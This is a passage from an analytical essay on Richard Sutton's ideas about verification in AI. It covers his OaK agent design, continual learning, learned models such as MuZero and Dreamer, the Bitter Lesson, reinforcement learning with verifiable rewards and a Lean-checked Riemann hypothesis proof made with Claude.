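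OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is his design for an agent that would find them. According to his summary in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a lecture at MIT in which Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys. A baby that hears a toy make a sound may try to get the sound again, learn a way of shaking the toy that works, and learn how long this usually takes. It can then use the sound in a larger plan, perhaps to attract a parent.

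OaK would choose predictions connected to something the agent can try to achieve. This improves on a list written by people, but it moves part of the difficulty to the first step, where the agent must still decide which of countless features deserve a task. There is little to test so far. Sutton told his audience at MIT that he could not show large-scale examples, mainly because OaK needs reliable continual learning and "we don't have it yet".

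### Learning without forgetting

Each of the Critterbot's nexting predictions had its own weights over fixed features, so correcting one prediction didn't affect the others. A deep neural network learns its own features, as OaK requires, but its predictions share those features, so correcting one prediction can damage many others. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that updating a whole model on a single example harms what it had already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it resembles the unforeseen interactions that Sutton complained of in hand-built systems. Long training can also cause the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less and less able to learn anything new.

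Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The system would learn a separate step size for each weight in the network. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would alter only a few weights and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights and use further learning to find out which were useful. Continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and his colleagues published in Nature, already does this. Javed thinks that developers would have to train a model with such methods from the start, because the model has to learn how to learn along with everything else.

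In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas" instead of more tweaks. The lab wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with present hardware but hopes it will be possible in five to ten years. On the podcast, Sutton says the lab's biggest ambition is a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent, which is very close to how he put it in 2001. His confidence in a solution deserves some weight given his record, but in May he had acknowledged that the field had been trying to solve this problem for 40 years.

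### Learning a model and planning with it

Sutton also says on the Sequoia Capital podcast that there are "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model" in AI, though he half expects a counterexample. He doesn't count systems such as AlphaGo, because people gave them the rules of the game.

MuZero, which DeepMind researchers including David Silver published in 2020, is a clear counterexample. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It turns the current position into an internal state, then predicts the next internal state and the reward that would follow each possible move. It searches through these predicted states much as Deep Blue searched through chess positions. It played the three board games at least about as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, even though it had to learn a substitute for the rules that AlphaZero was given to search with.

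A second example is Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and his colleagues. It learns a model of how its world responds to its actions and then practises inside the model. A version published in 2025 learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. Although Dreamer does not search before it acts, its practice inside the model should count as planning for Sutton, because his own list of principles describes thought as "learning from imagined experience".

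So the remark is false as he made it. In November 2001 he also complained that planning programs took the outcomes of actions as given. MuZero and Dreamer address that complaint, because training can correct their models when they predict the result of an action wrongly. Javed gives the same reason for preferring learned models to hand-written simulators, which improve only when people find out what is wrong with them.

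Javed immediately qualified Sutton's claim, however, adding "At least not with self-discovered abstractions". He was thinking of models that predict only the next second or millisecond. The qualified claim holds up much better. MuZero does discover a kind of abstraction, since nobody specifies what its internal states should represent, but it still looks ahead one move at a time, and Dreamer's model also advances in short, fixed steps. An agent that planned a five-hour journey in tenths of a second would have to chain 180,000 predictions, and small errors would soon add up. It would need only a few predictions if it had options for getting to the airport, boarding and flying. OaK is supposed to find such options for itself, but Sutton has yet to show that it can do so on a large scale.

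## The Bitter Lesson and the test posed by language models

The AI systems that contain the most knowledge today are language models, which learn first from text that people wrote rather than in the way Sutton proposed. Many of their supporters nevertheless cite another of Sutton's essays, *The Bitter Lesson*, to justify building ever larger models.

Sutton posted "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019. He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers who build in what they know improve their results quickly, but their method later stops improving, and a simpler one that uses far more computation overtakes it. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can use any amount of computation.

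One of his examples is a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and did much more computation. He gives similar examples from chess, Go and computer vision.

### One chess program, two explanations

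In both 2001 and 2019, Sutton argued that systems relying on built-in human knowledge eventually stop improving, and cited Deep Blue as an example of a better approach. In 2001 he stressed that Deep Blue could verify its moves by searching to see whether they led to good positions, so nobody had to maintain rules for choosing them. His 2019 essay doesn't mention verification and instead stresses that the search was massive and ran on special hardware.

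Either argument could be right even if the other were wrong. If computers had stopped getting faster in 2001, people would still have struggled to keep a huge store of facts correct. If people never made mistakes, a team that entered its knowledge by hand could still lose to one that used more computation.

The 2019 argument partly depends on the earlier one. A search needs some way to tell good results from bad, or extra computation will only produce more candidates. In chess and Go, the rules provide this by determining who has won. But *The Bitter Lesson* also counts as successes some systems that fall short of what Sutton asked for in 2001. Image recognisers typically learned from huge sets of pictures that people had labelled, so they have the same shortcoming as his chair detector.

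Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to these labels in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers had only moved the human work, since people still label the training pictures and design the network. For instance, the usual image-recognition network can recognise an object anywhere in the frame because its designers knew that objects can appear anywhere and built that knowledge into its structure. Brooks wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

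He is right that the human work doesn't disappear, but some kinds matter more than others. Designers build in the point about position once, and it helps with every picture. The work of labelling grows with the number of things the system has to learn, which is the kind of burden Sutton complained of in 2001.

### Are language models a case of the Bitter Lesson?

Language models fit one of Sutton's two arguments but not the other. They improve with more computation, as he recommended in 2019 that AI methods should, but they get most of their knowledge from people and have no experience of their own to check it against. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods that rely on human knowledge being surpassed. On the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast,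 he calls them both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed enormous scaling at first, but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than what people have written about it.

The negative half of this is a forecast and may turn out to be wrong. Patel asks why developers can't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but says it has always turned out badly in practice. He suspects this is because people get locked into the approach.

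The history of Go supports Sutton. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and played better. But AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is evidence against his view, even though he and David Silver cite it as an early sign of the "era of experience". It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Starting from human proofs does not appear to have locked anyone in.

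### What keeps their knowledge correct

Sutton's deeper objection is the one he had in 2001. He tells Patel that language models have "no ground truth" because nothing in their setup defines the right output. Patel answers that a model predicts the next word and learns from its mistakes. Sutton replies that the next word is what the model should output, whereas he wants a prediction of what the world will do in response.

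This conclusion seems a little hasty, because text contains many records of what happened in the world. If a chemist writes in a laboratory report that a liquid turned blue, a model that predicts "blue" has got something right about the liquid, though at second hand. But training treats false reports the same way. If most web pages on a subject repeat a mistake, a model gets better at predicting them by learning the mistake.

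On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton asks again what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He answers that, for a language model, people did a lot of further training after the first stage, made sure the knowledge was correct, and then froze it. This overstates how much people checked. Cyc's staff checked every axiom, but a large language model learns too much for people to check all of it.

Language models challenge what Sutton wrote in 2001. He said that as long as people had to find and correct the errors, we would never be able to build really large knowledge systems, and that such systems would always be "brittle and unreliable". Language models are very large knowledge systems, and their developers built them without solving the problem he described. They could do this because millions of people had already written down what they knew, and often corrected it, for reasons unrelated to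 AI, so no staff had to enter it again.

His prediction about reliability has held up better. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* cites research in which specialised legal tools gave false or invented answers to between 17 and 34 per cent of queries, even though they could look up documents. These tools are older than today's models, so the rate has probably fallen.

Silver and Sutton propose to replace what they call human prejudgement with grounded rewards, which measure consequences. If an expert scores a cake recipe after reading it, the system learns what the expert expects to taste good. When somebody instead bakes the cake, eats it and says whether it was tasty, the system learns from what happened. They count this second reward as grounded even though a person supplies it. They think a system trained only on prejudgement can't discover anything its judges fail to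 appreciate.

### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton makes the same complaint more generally in "AI Creativity and Discovery", a talk posted on 31 May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as a system varying what it does, evaluating the results and keeping what works. In his view, ordinary generative AI can produce variations but cannot identify which of the new ones are good, so it does not keep them.

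Sutton uses "ordinary" to mean models that do not evaluate their own output as they run. He says that AlphaProof, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are capable of true discovery because each has some means of evaluation. For example, a proof can be checked for validity and a program can be tested. Claude Code is a language model with tools, so Sutton no longer objects to language models as such.

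Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, disputes the line Sutton draws between language models and AlphaFold. AlphaFold does look like a poor example for Sutton. It learned from protein structures that people had worked out in the laboratory, much as a language model learns from text that people wrote. It also estimates its confidence in each prediction but cannot compare the prediction with the real protein. If that is enough for evaluation, a language model that estimates its own confidence should arguably qualify too. Sutton would do better to drop AlphaFold from his list and keep the systems that run a test.

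### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now give language models such tests during training, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and indicates its final answer. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a program then compares this answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Training adjusts the model to maximize its average reward.

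In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and the program scores each answer against the rest of the group:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If 2 out of 10 answers are right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer then scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each wrong one scores −0.5. Training makes the reasoning that led to the right answers more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But if all 10 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

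*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this without first showing the model worked solutions. Its researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Silver and Sutton quote the company's remark that it had only given the model the right incentives.

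Researchers disagree about what the model gains from such training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that trained models do better on a single attempt, but that the original models often do better when allowed many. Overall, the questions that only the original models solved outnumbered those that only the trained models solved. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one. On this view, training mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

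*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the measure is at fault, because a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the researchers counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, they found that training helped regardless of how many attempts they allowed. This is a fair criticism, particularly for AIME questions, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. But judging a chain of reasoning is much harder than comparing two numbers, so the new measure introduces its own errors.

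For Sutton's principle, the source of the test matters more. With an answer key, somebody has to supply a correct answer to every question, so the work grows with the number of questions, as it does with labelled chairs. A proof checker, by contrast, can test a proof of any theorem stated in its language, including theorems nobody has proved before, so it resembles the robot's test of whether it managed to sit down.

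### Which tasks have a test

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from the success of this kind of training to what he calls verifier's law. He holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The ideal task has an agreed standard of success, and a program can check an answer in seconds and check many at once. The result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and the program can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

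This is closer to a restatement of Sutton's principle, with a forecast added, than to a reply to him. People often read it as a reply because they take it as a reason for optimism about language models. Wei differs from Sutton mainly in being happy for people to build the test. He points out that they can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or test cases in advance.

Wei's conditions also leave out many tasks. His example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a similar list from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. To practice, the AI must be able to start again from the same point and make many attempts. A robot can check its belief that Leslie is in her office on Tuesday mornings, but only once a week.

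### Checking without an outside test

A language model might escape this limit if it could find its own mistakes simply by reviewing its answers. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 200 school-level arithmetic word problems, then asked it to review each answer for problems and answer again. Its score fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two, because the reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

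Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent when the researchers used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. The model could sometimes correct a wrong answer, but it could not reliably identify which answers were wrong. Sutton made a very similar complaint about robots that have the routines but lack the verifiers. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* concludes more generally that apparent gains from self-correction disappear without outside feedback.

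But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and that conclusion is probably too strong for models that have since trained on verifiable rewards. Patel describes how a model working on a mathematics problem will now stop, notice that it has taken the wrong approach and start again. DeepSeek's researchers saw their model begin to do this during training without being shown how. By training against an outside test, the model developed a habit of checking that it can use without the test, much as TD-Gammon learned from finished games to judge positions in the middle of one. It is uncertain how well this habit carries over to subjects where the model never had a test.

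### A proof bigger than anybody's head

The strongest case for language models comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one in which two ideas might combine. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

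Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a four-page note accompanied the code in place of a paper. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which looks after Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes similar results from earlier in the year, when DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote its proofs in Lean.

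Sutton's motto in 2001 was never to program anything bigger than your head. Nobody can hold the Lean proof's 17 million lines in their head, and Radar Digital notes in *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) that five days after the announcement there was still no complete explanation for human readers. Mathematicians could accept the proof anyway, because they did not have to check it line by line. They did have to check that the theorem proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, and Yates (2026) says in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a computer check cannot replace this step. But it only requires reading the theorem's statement and its definitions, which are a tiny part of the whole.

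The proof fits the verification principle very well, but it counts against some of what Sutton has said about language models. He told Patel that they were "starting in the wrong place" because they work without a goal or any sense of better and worse. Claude started there, with human text, and later helped prove something that people had failed to prove for 167 years. Perhaps a system that learned only from experience would have proved it sooner, but nobody has built one that can do such work.

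Sutton's reply to cases like this, given on the Sequoia Capital podcast, is that in mathematics we know the operators, and Lean will take us from one state of a proof to the next. He had told Patel that mathematics is therefore more like standard planning, whereas a system has to learn how the empirical world responds. He is right about the individual steps, since people fixed the rules of Lean in advance, just as Tesauro fixed the rules of backgammon. But the rules only determine which steps are allowed, and there are endlessly many allowed steps at every point. Nobody told Alpöge or Claude which ideas to combine. Sutton's reply explains why there was a test to pass, but it takes little away from the achievement of passing it.

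Sutton could better reply that his principle covers maintaining knowledge as well as creating it. The proof is excellent evidence about creating knowledge but almost none about maintaining it, because a theorem stays true once proved, while Leslie can change her hours at any time. A language model that can search the web or read her calendar may retrieve her new hours and use them for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. Developers can retrain a model. Javed mentions on the podcast that the makers of the programming tool Cursor collect data from many users and update its autocomplete model in one batch. That works for habits that thousands of programmers share, but it would not teach the model when to find Leslie in her office.
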